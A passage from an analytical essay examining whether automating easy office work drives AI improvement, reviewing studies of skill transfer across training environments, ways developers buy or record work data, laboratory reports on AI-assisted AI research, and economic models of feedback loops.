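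The researchers tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details during training. In the household environment, for example, the model might read that a monitor was showing a shopping page. In all six comparisons, this raised scores in the other environments, by 6 to 43 per cent compared with ordinary training. Adding a little variety within one environment can therefore make a model's skill less narrow, and it takes almost no extra work.

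If training in one environment makes a model worse in others, a developer can often recover the loss by training it in those too. Xi and colleagues trained a model in the shop and then in the crafting game, and its score in the shop barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. Models trained in all five environments one after another did about as well as models trained in all of them at once. Developers can therefore add skills to a model one at a time, but they still have to build an environment for each skill.

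Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) got better results in *CrossEnv* by training models on tasks that involve several simulated business services. For example, a model might have to reserve a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time, the hotel's location and the traveller's tastes. They trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 2,954 examples and tested them on four outside benchmarks. The largest model's score rose from 1.7 to 10.8 on planning and from 14.4 to 23.6 on general assistant work, but only from 11.5 to 12.3 on tasks that involve dealing with customers. The scores were still low.

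The researchers also tested combinations of familiar services that had never appeared together in training. The largest model's success rate rose by 16 points on these, compared with 28 on combinations it had practised. An office needs this kind of carry-over when it links invoice software with delivery software. These results do not show that the model could cope with a service it had never seen.

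| Study | Training and test | Model size (parameters) | Average gain on other work | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and colleagues | 363 office tasks, then 731 software tasks | 122 billion | 5.8 points | About 35 software tasks lost, against 77 newly solved |
| Xi and colleagues | One of five environments, then the other four | 3 and 7 billion | 3.32 and 3.44 points | 12 of 40 combinations fell, the worst by 18 points |
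| Liu and colleagues | One of four environments, then the others | 8 billion | A loss of about 4.4 points after learning from examples, and 9.5 points without it | 16 of 18 combinations fell |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,954 examples from business services, then four outside benchmarks | 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | About 2.0, 5.6 and 6.5 points | No overall benchmark score fell, but some parts did |

The gains are not directly comparable, since a point on one test may be harder to earn than a point on another. But the two studies with the larger gains trained models on many kinds of business task, while the other two trained them in one environment at a time. This pattern fits Mechanize's hypothesis, but differences in the studies' models, methods and tests could also explain it.

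### Experiments that changed the amount of variety

Xi, Liu and their colleagues mainly changed which environment a model trained in, and Ritchie and colleagues used a single set of training tasks. None of them trained one model on a narrow range of work and another on a wide range, with everything else equal. Yu and colleagues came closer. They trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning, either on tasks that each used one service or on tasks that each combined several. The combined tasks gave better results on all three benchmarks they compared, for example 20.0 against 15.4 on general assistant work. However, this comparison varies how complicated each task is, not how many kinds of work the model sees.

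*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that some researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts at the same tasks, others to mean adding tasks that follow the same rules, and others to mean building new worlds with different rules. Mechanize's hypothesis is mainly about building new worlds.

The clearest evidence that varied training helps comes from reasoning problems. In *RLVE* (2025), researchers trained the same four models on collections of environments of different sizes, then tested them on 50 environments kept out of training. Larger collections gave consistently better results. Each environment can generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on fewer environments did not do worse for lack of practice material. A program can check the answers to these problems, and most paid work is harder to check that way.

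*Terminal-Universe* (2026) holds the amount of data fixed more strictly, for tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. The researchers started with 17,558 environments, each with one task and one worked solution, and doubled the data in three ways. Adding new environments raised the score from 53.2 to 56.0. Adding a second task in each environment, or a second solution to each task, gave a score of about 54. The 2.8-point gain is smaller than the 3.3-point variation reported with the higher score, so it is weak evidence on its own. All the environments also involve the same general kind of work.

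Two studies of reasoning and code also suggest that varied training helps, but both changed other things besides variety. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments. The artificial problems led to better scores on mathematics tests, which neither training set covered, but they differed from the real ones in more than their variety. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), researchers divided a fixed budget of about 220,000 problems between deduction (working out what follows from given facts) and abduction (looking for the best explanation of them). Mixtures gave more stable results than either kind alone.

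More variety in training does not always help. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments in which models have to interpret images, and kept total computing fixed as they increased the number used for training. Scores did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. Because computing was fixed, each added environment left less practice in the others, so the models may have had too little practice in some of them.

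Environments can also interfere with one another. Zhu and colleagues compared the adjustments that training in each environment made to the model, and found that some pairs of environments changed it in opposite directions. They used these comparisons to pick 30 environments that covered many abilities with little conflict, and models trained on those 30 did better than models trained on all 200. In unseen environments that take a single step, the smaller model scored 13.8 before training, 17.6 after training on all 200, and 21.0 after training on the chosen 30. It scored 17.9 after training on a different 30, spread evenly across categories that people had drawn up.

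Job titles are also human-made categories. If the result holds for paid work, a developer who picks 20 occupations because their names sound different may not get much useful variety. Some of those occupations may require nearly the same skills, and the tasks within a single occupation may vary widely in the skills they require.

Skill can also fail to carry over between occupations even when the tools are identical. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that write instructions for themselves and improve them with experience. Agents refined instructions for handling PDF files in two professional roles. The refined instructions raised scores by 11.7 and 6.2 points in the same role, but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in the other. The refinement changed only the written instructions, not the model itself.

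### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would hold the total amount of training fixed and change only how many occupations it covers. Researchers could list 30 occupations that people do mostly on computers and set ten aside. One group of models would practise 2,000 tasks from a single occupation, and another would practise 100 tasks from each of the remaining 20. All the models would start from the same version, use the same amount of computing and then attempt tasks from the ten occupations set aside. If Mechanize's claim about variety is right, the models trained on 20 occupations should do clearly better.

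The single-occupation group would need several models, each trained on a different occupation. In Xi and colleagues' study, the choice of environment determined whether the result in the shop was a large gain or a large loss. With only one single-occupation model, the test might compare 20 occupations with an unusually good or bad one.

The researchers would also have to match the difficulty and length of the tasks. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that practice on more complex coding tasks carried over better, and that longer attempts also carried over better when the amount of data was the same. If the 20 occupations happened to include longer tasks, the models that practised them might do better for that reason alone.

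Training some further models on the ten occupations set aside, using different tasks from those in the test, would help show how much direct practice raises scores. A 5-point rise from practising other occupations would be more than half of that gain if direct practice adds 8 points, but only a tenth if it adds 50.

Premise 5 needs one more comparison. Researchers could choose the 20 training occupations from those that are easy to program and the test occupations from those that are hard to program, perhaps using the index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink to rank them. Good results on the hard occupations would support the argument directly. Carry-over between two easy office jobs would not be enough, because engineers could have automated both.

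The test would have to be large. If models succeed at about a quarter of the tasks, researchers would need roughly 3,300 scored tasks per model to reliably detect a difference of 3 percentage points, assuming each model attempts different tasks. Xi and colleagues found gains of about that size. Detecting a 6-point difference would take about 800 tasks per model. Giving every model the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but the subset of GDPval that many researchers use has only 220 tasks.

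Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphForge*, come closest to such a test. They used O*NET occupations to decide what kinds of work to cover, then had an AI agent collect real files for each task, such as company filings and public reports. GLM-5.2, the model behind that agent, attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept records of 2,169 highly rated attempts from 15 of 16 broad sectors of the economy for training. After training on these records, a 27-billion-parameter model gained 65.7 points on GDPval and a 35-billion-parameter model gained 101.7, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

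Only 13 of GDPval's 44 occupations appeared in the training data, so Su and colleagues could compare gains on 65 tasks from covered occupations with gains on 155 tasks from uncovered ones. A judge compared the same model's work before and after training, and preferred the trained version's 69.2 per cent of the time for covered occupations and 73.9 per cent for uncovered ones, counting ties as half. The gap is well within the margin of error. The researchers also found no files in common between the training data and the test.

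This is good evidence that skill carries over between office occupations. It is weaker evidence that training on a variety of occupations helps, because Su and colleagues did not train a comparison model on only a few. An occupation left out of training may also be closely related to one that was included. The model learned by imitating successful attempts rather than by reinforcement learning, so the result does not test Mechanize's proposed method.

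The quality of the training data is another concern for work such as accounting. Su and colleagues deliberately damaged finished work to test the AI judge that had selected the attempts used for training. Deleting a worksheet that a requirement depended on lowered the score for that requirement by an average of 0.377, where 1 means fully met. Changing individual numbers lowered it by only 0.022. The model may therefore have learned from some attempts that looked professional but contained wrong figures.

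Practice in an occupation gave no measurable advantage over practice in other occupations, which suggests that the model mostly learned skills common to office work, such as finding the right files, building spreadsheets and following a brief. In an earlier Surge study, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), a model trained in a single simulated company also improved on outside tests of tool use, which is consistent with this. If the skills are common to office work, models trained on one sufficiently varied office job might do as well on the ten excluded occupations as models trained on 20. That result would support carry-over between jobs but count against Mechanize's claim that carry-over requires thousands of environments.

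## Whether the improvement has to come from replacing jobs

Su and colleagues made models better at office work without automating anyone's job. Results like this raise an objection to premise 4, the claim that automating easy work produces the feedback that improves the technology. Perhaps the technology improves first, for other reasons, and companies automate jobs once it is good enough.

Under both accounts, machines take over easy work first and harder work later, so the order of events can't show which is right. The accounts differ on what would have happened if companies had left the easy work to people. If feedback from automating that work drives progress, the technology would have improved more slowly. If the objection is right, it would have improved at about the same pace, using public writing, work that developers copy without replacing anyone, and research done by AI.

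### Public writing

OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on filtered web pages, along with books and Wikipedia. People wrote this text to teach, sell, argue and entertain, and very little of it came from automated work. The model could translate, answer questions and write simple programs before any company had used it to automate a job. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a technical summary from 2025, describes a similar approach, with training on public web documents, code, images, audio and video, followed by examples of instructions, people's preferences between answers, and data on using tools.

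This is the strongest example for the objection, because language models made more kinds of office work easy to program than any earlier method had. Much of the computing hardware also came from outside automation. In 2012 researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks, on two graphics cards sold for playing video games.

Earlier automation did help indirectly. Companies bought computers to do payroll, typesetting and filing, and as people got used to working on computers, they put a vast amount of writing into digital form. If clerks and typists had stayed with paper, developers would have had much less text to train on. But the benefit arrived decades later and nobody had planned it. Computers were also a general purpose technology that universities and hobbyists used for their own reasons, so nobody can say how much of the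 text depended on automated office work. This history supports the weak conclusion, that automating easy work makes some later automation better or cheaper, but gives little support to the strong one.

Public writing also leaves out most of how people work. A company's published accounts include its estimate of bad debts, but not the phone calls and old emails behind the estimate. Developers who want models to do that kind of work have had to get examples elsewhere.

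### Paying professionals to teach models

One way to get training data is to buy it. Tangermann (2026), in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Mercor hired tens of thousands of contractors in 2025, after signing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. One contractor, a video editor, captioned and rated clips for six months. Another, a motoring journalist who had lost a job in 2024, criticised AI-written news articles.

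Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That buys roughly 17,600 hours of work a day, or eight-hour days for about 2,200 people. But the pay is not reliable. Tangermann reports that Mercor dismissed thousands of data labellers, then rehired them for a similar project at much lower rates. Mercor also caught some contractors using AI to rate AI output, which defeats the purpose of hiring people.

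Other developers ask for work that people have already done. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία* relays a Wired report that OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real files, not summaries, from past and current jobs, such as spreadsheets, presentations and collections of code. Contractors had to remove confidential and personal information first, and OpenAI pointed them to a ChatGPT tool for doing so. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that developers who do this take a great risk because they rely on contractors to judge what is confidential. For example, a clerk from the wholesaler could easily upload a reconciliation that reveals a supplier's prices.

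Developers can avoid that problem by inventing the company. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces* summarises a December 2026 article in The Atlantic about Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer that exists only as a training environment. Turing, the technology company that built it, gave the imaginary employees salaries, personal lives, performance reviews and disputes. Former lawyers, investment bankers and consultants create similar material for professional work. One invented lawsuit, over a death in an assisted-living home, includes more than 100 documents, among them a death certificate. Turing's *Expert RL Environments Built for Frontier Standards* describes each of the company's training environments as a package of prompts, starting data and programs that check the results.

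Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that the San Francisco start-up Plato raised $16 million from investors in October to build simulated jobs.

The wholesaler's software vendor could get examples much faster by buying them than by waiting for automated invoices to produce them. Suppose it hires former accounts clerks to write 500 realistic supplier disputes, and each takes four hours to write and check. Even at $85 an hour, this would cost $170,000, or $340 for each of the vendor's 500 customers. The software could learn about disputes before any clerk's invoice typing was automated.

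### Echoverse and its fictional applications

*Echoverse*, by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft, is one of the most detailed accounts of how to build such environments. They made working imitations of ten kinds of application, including email, online banking and health records administration. The real applications are poor places to practise, because a mistake could send a message to a real person or move real money, and nobody can reset the account afterwards.

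AI agents did most of the construction, under human supervision. People wrote a few example scenarios, and agents expanded them into a specification and a list of claims that a program could check. Agents then wrote the application, tested each claim and repaired what failed. Other agents created tasks from the records in the application's database, such as making a booking with particular dates and guests. The system grades an attempt by comparing the database before and after, so a model can't pass by reporting a booking it didn't make.

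The larger model GPT-5.4 then attempted the tasks, and its 21,009 successful attempts became training examples for a model with 9 billion parameters. Across 14 sets of tests, the small model's average success rate rose from 36.5 to 67.1 per cent, compared with 80.7 for GPT-5.4. Two of the 12 environments each give practice with a single awkward control, such as a calendar for picking dates. Training on just those two raised success with unfamiliar date pickers from 34.0 to 57.3 per cent.

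The quality of the imitation mattered. For two real websites, the researchers built a simple imitation with short tasks and a more thorough one in which early choices affected later steps. On the recipe site Allrecipes, success fell from 80 to 75 per cent after training on the simple version and rose to 85 after training on the thorough one. On Hugging Face, the simple version made no difference and the thorough one raised success from 48 to 65 per cent. There were only a few dozen tasks per site, so the gain on Hugging Face amounts to about six tasks and the fall on Allrecipes to about two. Because the numbers are so small, Pandya and colleagues treat the results only as evidence that a poor imitation can be worse than none, and do not estimate how much thoroughness helps.

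No employer had to replace anyone to get these results, but part of the process does fit the argument. AI agents wrote the software in which another model practised banking and health administration, and writing software was among the first kinds of office work that AI could largely do. Automated work in one field thus made it cheaper to automate others, though the researchers don't say how much the agents saved.

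### Recording employees at work

Employers can also record work as people do it. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, explains that Meta's models struggled with ordinary computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wanted AI agents eventually to do most of the work and to learn from the cases where staff had felt the need to step in.

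More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, partly because it might capture passwords or immigration documents (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. An engineer later discovered that people across the company could see the recordings, including private conversations. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reported in June that Meta had suspended the programme, and the suspension was still in force in September. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data, so the episode provides no evidence about how useful such recordings are.

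It does show how hard they can be to collect, even for an employer with every practical means of doing so. Workers may also reasonably suspect that they are training their replacements. Realtid's *Fler anställda larmar*, which relays interviews by The Guardian, describes an American marketing writer who was assigned to build the company's internal AI processes and lost the job two weeks after finishing the documentation.

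### What copying work does to the argument

Copied work weakens premise 4 as a claim about what must happen, because automated jobs are only one of several sources of data and developers can buy the others at any time. It also weakens the case for the expected order, since developers don't have to start with simple work. The invented wrongful-death lawsuit, for example, is far from simple.

Two parts of the argument still hold. The variety of jobs is useful because any job people can demonstrate could provide lessons, whether or not a machine has taken it over. Ease also still affects which jobs developers copy first, since work with checkable results is easier to copy. The lawsuit is hard for a person to analyze, but the results can be checked because somebody wrote all the documents and knows what a good analysis should find in them.

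Investors can also fund improvement earlier than the five premises suggest. Plato's investors are spending before the simulated jobs have led to much automation, because they expect large profits from automating real ones. Such funding depends on investors continuing to believe in the savings, which will be easier if some automation has already paid off.

### The case for broad automation

AI could also improve by doing AI research. If it did enough of this, automating that one occupation would matter far more than automating all the easy ones. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who later helped found Mechanize, argued against this expectation in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), partly from economic history.

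American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. More equipment per worker accounted for about half of that. Another 0.8 points came from total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra work and equipment don't explain. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 points of this to private research and development and about the same to public research, so research accounts for around 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20 per cent. They also note that American companies spend about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on research, which is close to the ratio between the contributions of equipment and private research to growth.

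These figures support the argument about easy jobs less than they seem to. If research accounts for 0.4 of the 0.8 points, then learning by doing, better management and the spread of good practice together account for the other 0.4, so learning from automated work has contributed at most about as much as research. The largest contribution came from buying more equipment, which doesn't require anyone to learn anything. The figures also describe growth in the whole economy, so they are weak evidence about what improves AI, where research could matter much more.

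Erdil and Barnett's other main point is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. If the number of chips stays fixed, more AI researchers may soon run out of useful things to do. Economists measure how well one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, the σ that described substitution between tasks in the data model. Suppose research output is

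(½E^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

E is the amount of thinking by researchers, C is computing, and both start at 1. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × C. The table shows how much research output grows as AI adds thinking while computing stays fixed.

| How well thinking replaces computing | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times the output | 10 times | No limit |
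| σ = 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| σ = 0.4 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing and conclude that a speed-up from software alone would fade before it had made AI ten times as efficient. In this version of the formula, it ends at five times. But the manufacturing figure may not hold for AI research, for which they acknowledge nobody has a good estimate. A small difference in this figure matters a great deal, because at 1 or above there is no ceiling.

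They expect progress to come mainly from building more computing capacity. As AI takes over ordinary work, the economy grows and can afford more chips. Automating jobs would therefore help improve AI even if developers learned nothing from the automated jobs.

Critics have replied that AI research may be one of the earlier jobs to be automated, because it seems to meet the condition for profitable automation. AI researchers are very highly paid, so even an expensive model can cost less. Mistakes do little harm, because a team can discard a failed experiment and a project's value depends mostly on its best ideas. The work is lightly regulated compared with medicine, and AI companies understand it and have years of records of it. AI might also improve chip design, which would ease the limit on computing.

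Part of Erdil and Barnett's evidence was that programming tools, including early AI ones, had not caused an explosion in research. The critics also point out that in early 2025 the AI tools were still weak, and few organisations had changed how they worked to use them.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Reports from inside the laboratories give some evidence on this dispute. In September Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company rated work from internal records, such as Slack messages, on a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. "Led" refers to AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than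 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least did large parts of it under close direction, and none was at AL5.

CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Their judgement was also improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its success rate against the human researcher's choice rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

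The share of work that Claude leads does not measure speed, because Claude might lead many tasks that nobody was waiting for. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its research was significantly faster with AI but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Such judgements are hard to make. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, since METR's research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also faulted the report for overlooking the possibility that AI speeds up research considerably before automating all of it.

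Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. But agents handled only 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April, and people had to help with the rest.

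The laboratory also tracked its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This increase of about 30 per cent was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing. The report's judgement about acceleration relied on a survey of 12 senior staff, so METR's criticism may apply here too.

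At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, gave the Financial Times a different account. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he attributed the faster releases and better performance of recent Gemini models partly to AI helping to develop its successors. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure in the interview for the size of the effect.

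Both accounts could be true. Three more Gemini 4 models had followed Argon by then, and a real improvement of 30 per cent would be too small to confirm with the October index. Still, only the October finding came with measurements, and the head of a laboratory trying to catch up with its rivals has reasons to sound optimistic. On present evidence, AI makes AI research somewhat faster, but nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

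This kind of feedback resembles the argument in one respect, since programming is varied work with many easy, checkable parts that companies automated early. Programming also produces the technology itself, so the gains do not have to pass from one industry to another before they help. But the feedback requires only one occupation. If it became strong enough, automating invoices, lift driving and customer service would contribute little besides money, and the wide range of human jobs would matter mainly as a list of things for better models to do later.

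### What real use still supplies

An imitation workplace contains only what its makers thought to include. Pandya and colleagues call an environment deep if it supports every workflow in its set of tasks, but someone has to choose those workflows. A fictional wholesaler would include the driver who came back with six boxes missing only if a former clerk remembered such a case.

Automation systems also need a large volume of cases to learn the rare ones. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 has a particular fault. A sample of 1,000 real invoices has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. The wholesaler, with 72,000 invoices a year, would see about seven. A vendor with 500 customers of that size would see about 3,600, enough to learn from. Mark Taubert, a palliative care doctor in Wales, recorded hours of conversation to train a chatbot for cancer patients, according to Realtid. The chatbot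 answered about half of the questions correctly and got stuck when patients misspelt words, used dialect or confused the names of medicines.

Recording clerks at work would also capture odd invoices, so collecting rare cases requires real work but not always automated work. Some lessons can be learned only when the software does the job. For example, a fraudster who learns that the software pays any invoice under $500 without human review will start sending invoices for $490. Nobody sends those invoices to a fictional company, or to a real one where a clerk still reads every invoice.

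The Echoverse model that trained only on awkward controls improved by 23 points on unfamiliar date pickers in simulation, but by only 4.8 points, from 29.5 to 34.3 per cent, on a public test that uses real websites. The difference is probably partly because many of the public test's tasks don't depend on the controls the model had practised.

Users also notice things that an automatic check ignores. The Echoverse check tolerates changes beyond those the task asked for, so a model that marks an email as read and also stars it still passes. A customer wouldn't mind the star, but the wholesaler would mind if software paid the right invoice and also changed the supplier's bank details. Cursor retrains on users' reactions while those programmers keep working with the tool, so a developer can learn from such judgements without replacing the people who make them. Staff who correct a software assistant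 provide the same kind of information.

Revenue also comes from real use, though at first it need not come from automating jobs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and other initiatives in 2026, according to Mint, and most of its income comes from advertising. Most other developers lack such a business and depend on investors, who were already uneasy about Alphabet's costs, and on customers, who will keep paying only if the software does enough useful work.

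## How strong the feedback must be to keep automation spreading

Customers who pay for automation help fund better machines, but they may not pay enough to keep automation spreading. If the money from each round of automated tasks funds improvements that make only half as many new tasks worth automating, automation spreads for a while and then stalls. The conclusion that feedback alone carries automation to all jobs therefore depends on how large each round is compared with the one before.

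### The feedback ratio

Suppose a first round of automation covers 10 per cent of all tasks. If it makes a further 5 per cent possible, which makes 2.5 per cent possible, and so on, the rounds add up to 20 per cent. If each round is nine-tenths as large as the last, they add up to 100 per cent, though it takes 22 rounds to reach 90. The feedback ratio is the size of one round divided by the size of the round before it. While it stays constant and below 1,

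total = first round / (1 − ratio).

| Feedback ratio | Total if the first round covers 10 per cent | Total if it covers 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 0.8 | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 0.9 | 100 per cent, approached ever more slowly | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 100 per cent after 10 rounds | 100 per cent after 20 rounds |
| 1.2 | 100 per cent after 7 rounds | 100 per cent after 9 rounds |

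If the feedback ratio is 1 or more, automation keeps spreading until it reaches every task, however small the first round was. Below 1, the outcome also depends on how many tasks were easy to automate at the start.

Suppose software companies automate tasks for which employers paid $100 billion in wages. Before rivals copy the software and push down its price, the companies earn enough to spend $20 billion on research. If each dollar of research makes it worthwhile to automate tasks that cost employers another $2.50 in wages, the next round covers $50 billion in wages. The ratio of the second round to the first is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

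The ratio rises if automation saves more per task, if developers reinvest more of what they earn, or if an improvement made for one task helps with many others. It falls if competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers, if research gets harder, or if the remaining tasks are much harder than the automated ones. Data and know-how also raise the ratio, because they make each dollar of research more productive.

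Even a low ratio speeds up automation when technology also improves for outside reasons. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and university research or cheaper chips make another 2 per cent of tasks possible to automate in every round after the first. The rounds then shrink towards 4 per cent of tasks instead of zero, and automation covers all tasks in 22 rounds, compared with 46 without feedback. Automation can therefore progress steadily from easy work to hard even if the ratio is well below 1.

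### The revenue loop in equations

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make the most careful attempt to work out the threshold for AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops to get the total.

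The basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model to the same standard. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements. Without any growth in staff or computing, progress speeds up if the total elasticity is above 1 and slows, but does not stop, if it is below 1. At 0.5, efficiency grows with the square of time, so if the first tenfold gain arrives by year 10, the second arrives by about year 32 and the third by year 100.

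A richer version adds money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing and more data. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

qc/(1 − a) + m(t + d) + mcx/(1 − a) > 1.

The first term is the loop in which AI improves AI research. The second is revenue that pays for the computing and data used in training. The third is revenue that pays for researchers' computing.

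| Letter | Which quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| c | Capability, with algorithmic efficiency | About 6.5, the best-measured term |
| t | Capability, with training computing | Also about 6.5, since the estimate of c assumes the two are equal |
| a | The pace of algorithmic improvement, with the efficiency already reached | Known only in combination with research effort |
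| x | The same pace, with computing for experiments and for AI researchers | Rough figures for experiments, none for running AI researchers |
| q | The same pace, with capability | Almost no direct evidence |
| d | Capability, with data | Almost no evidence, even on what developers spend |
| m | Revenue, with capability | Revenue figures, but no separate estimate of the effect of capability |

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They define capability so that each additional point on the index multiplies it by about 2.7. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.

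For the first term, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so a 1 per cent rise in effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1 per cent. The loop then sustains itself if each extra index point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from little or no measurable benefit to a speed-up that they put at four times. That is a gain of 9 per cent a point, or about 0.6 of the required rate, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

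They left revenue out of this calculation, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. As a rough illustration of its possible effect, suppose each index point raises developers' revenue by 4 per cent, and computing of every kind grows in proportion. If computing makes up two-thirds of research costs, the revenue terms add 0.26 and 0.17, bringing the total to about 1. If AI has only doubled engineers' productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, each point would have to raise revenue by between 6 and 7 per cent to reach the same total.

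Developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the 16 points took about 15 months, revenue grew about 9 per cent per point, which would be more than enough if better models had caused all of the growth. But some of it came from customers starting to use abilities that models already had. Outside investors, rather than customers, pay for most of the developers' spending, and computing can grow in proportion to revenue only while chips and electricity remain available at similar prices. This calculation shows that revenue could plausibly determine whether the total passes 1, but not that it has done so.

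Feedback that rises above 1 only for a while would not be enough either. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process 100 times more efficient, the total computing falls by only about half. Progress speeds up and then stalls because AI can't improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

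The first loop also needs only a narrow kind of capability. Models could become much better at improving algorithms, where a program can often check the results, without improving much at the work most people do. The total could then pass 1 while clerks still handled supplier disputes. Automating ordinary jobs contributes mainly through revenue and data, the two of the three terms with the least evidence.

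### A simulation of revenue paying for automation

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI simulated the revenue loop for the whole world economy. Investment buys computing and research, which make AI more capable. AI takes over more tasks, output grows, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The model tracks "effective compute", raw computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

GATE assumes that once AI passes a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same share of tasks. If five tenfold increases separate the threshold from full automation, each one automates a fifth of the tasks that remained at the threshold. Keeping every round of automation as large as the last is therefore demanding, because each round must lead to another tenfold increase in effective compute.

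Recent growth in effective compute has met this requirement. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold a year. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year. Part of that growth comes from rising budgets, which cannot keep multiplying for long. If spending started at $500 billion and tripled every year, in the fifth year it would pass $50 trillion, roughly what all the world's workers earn.

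The best level of AI investment in the simulation is nevertheless far higher than what anyone invests. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts it at $25 trillion for 2025, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. It is so high because full automation would capture much of those $50 trillion in earnings. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found it startling that the default scenario had world output growing by 23 per cent in 2027.

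These figures assume a planner who invests for everyone's long-term benefit and, in the basic version, knows exactly how much automation each investment will bring. Real investors don't know this and cannot collect all the benefits. Users can add both complications to the model, and doing so lowers investment. Epoch AI also lists reasons why the simulation's estimates could be too conservative, chiefly that it ignores any help AI gives to research outside AI.

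GATE is less useful for deciding whether feedback can reach every task, because it assumes that automation eventually reaches 100 per cent. This holds even when users make the planner unsure whether AI will stall. The model also leaves out data, so with enough computing, a task with no recordings to learn from is as easy to automate as any other. GATE does show how the feedback loop would work if computing were the main obstacle, and how much money it would need.

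### Weak links

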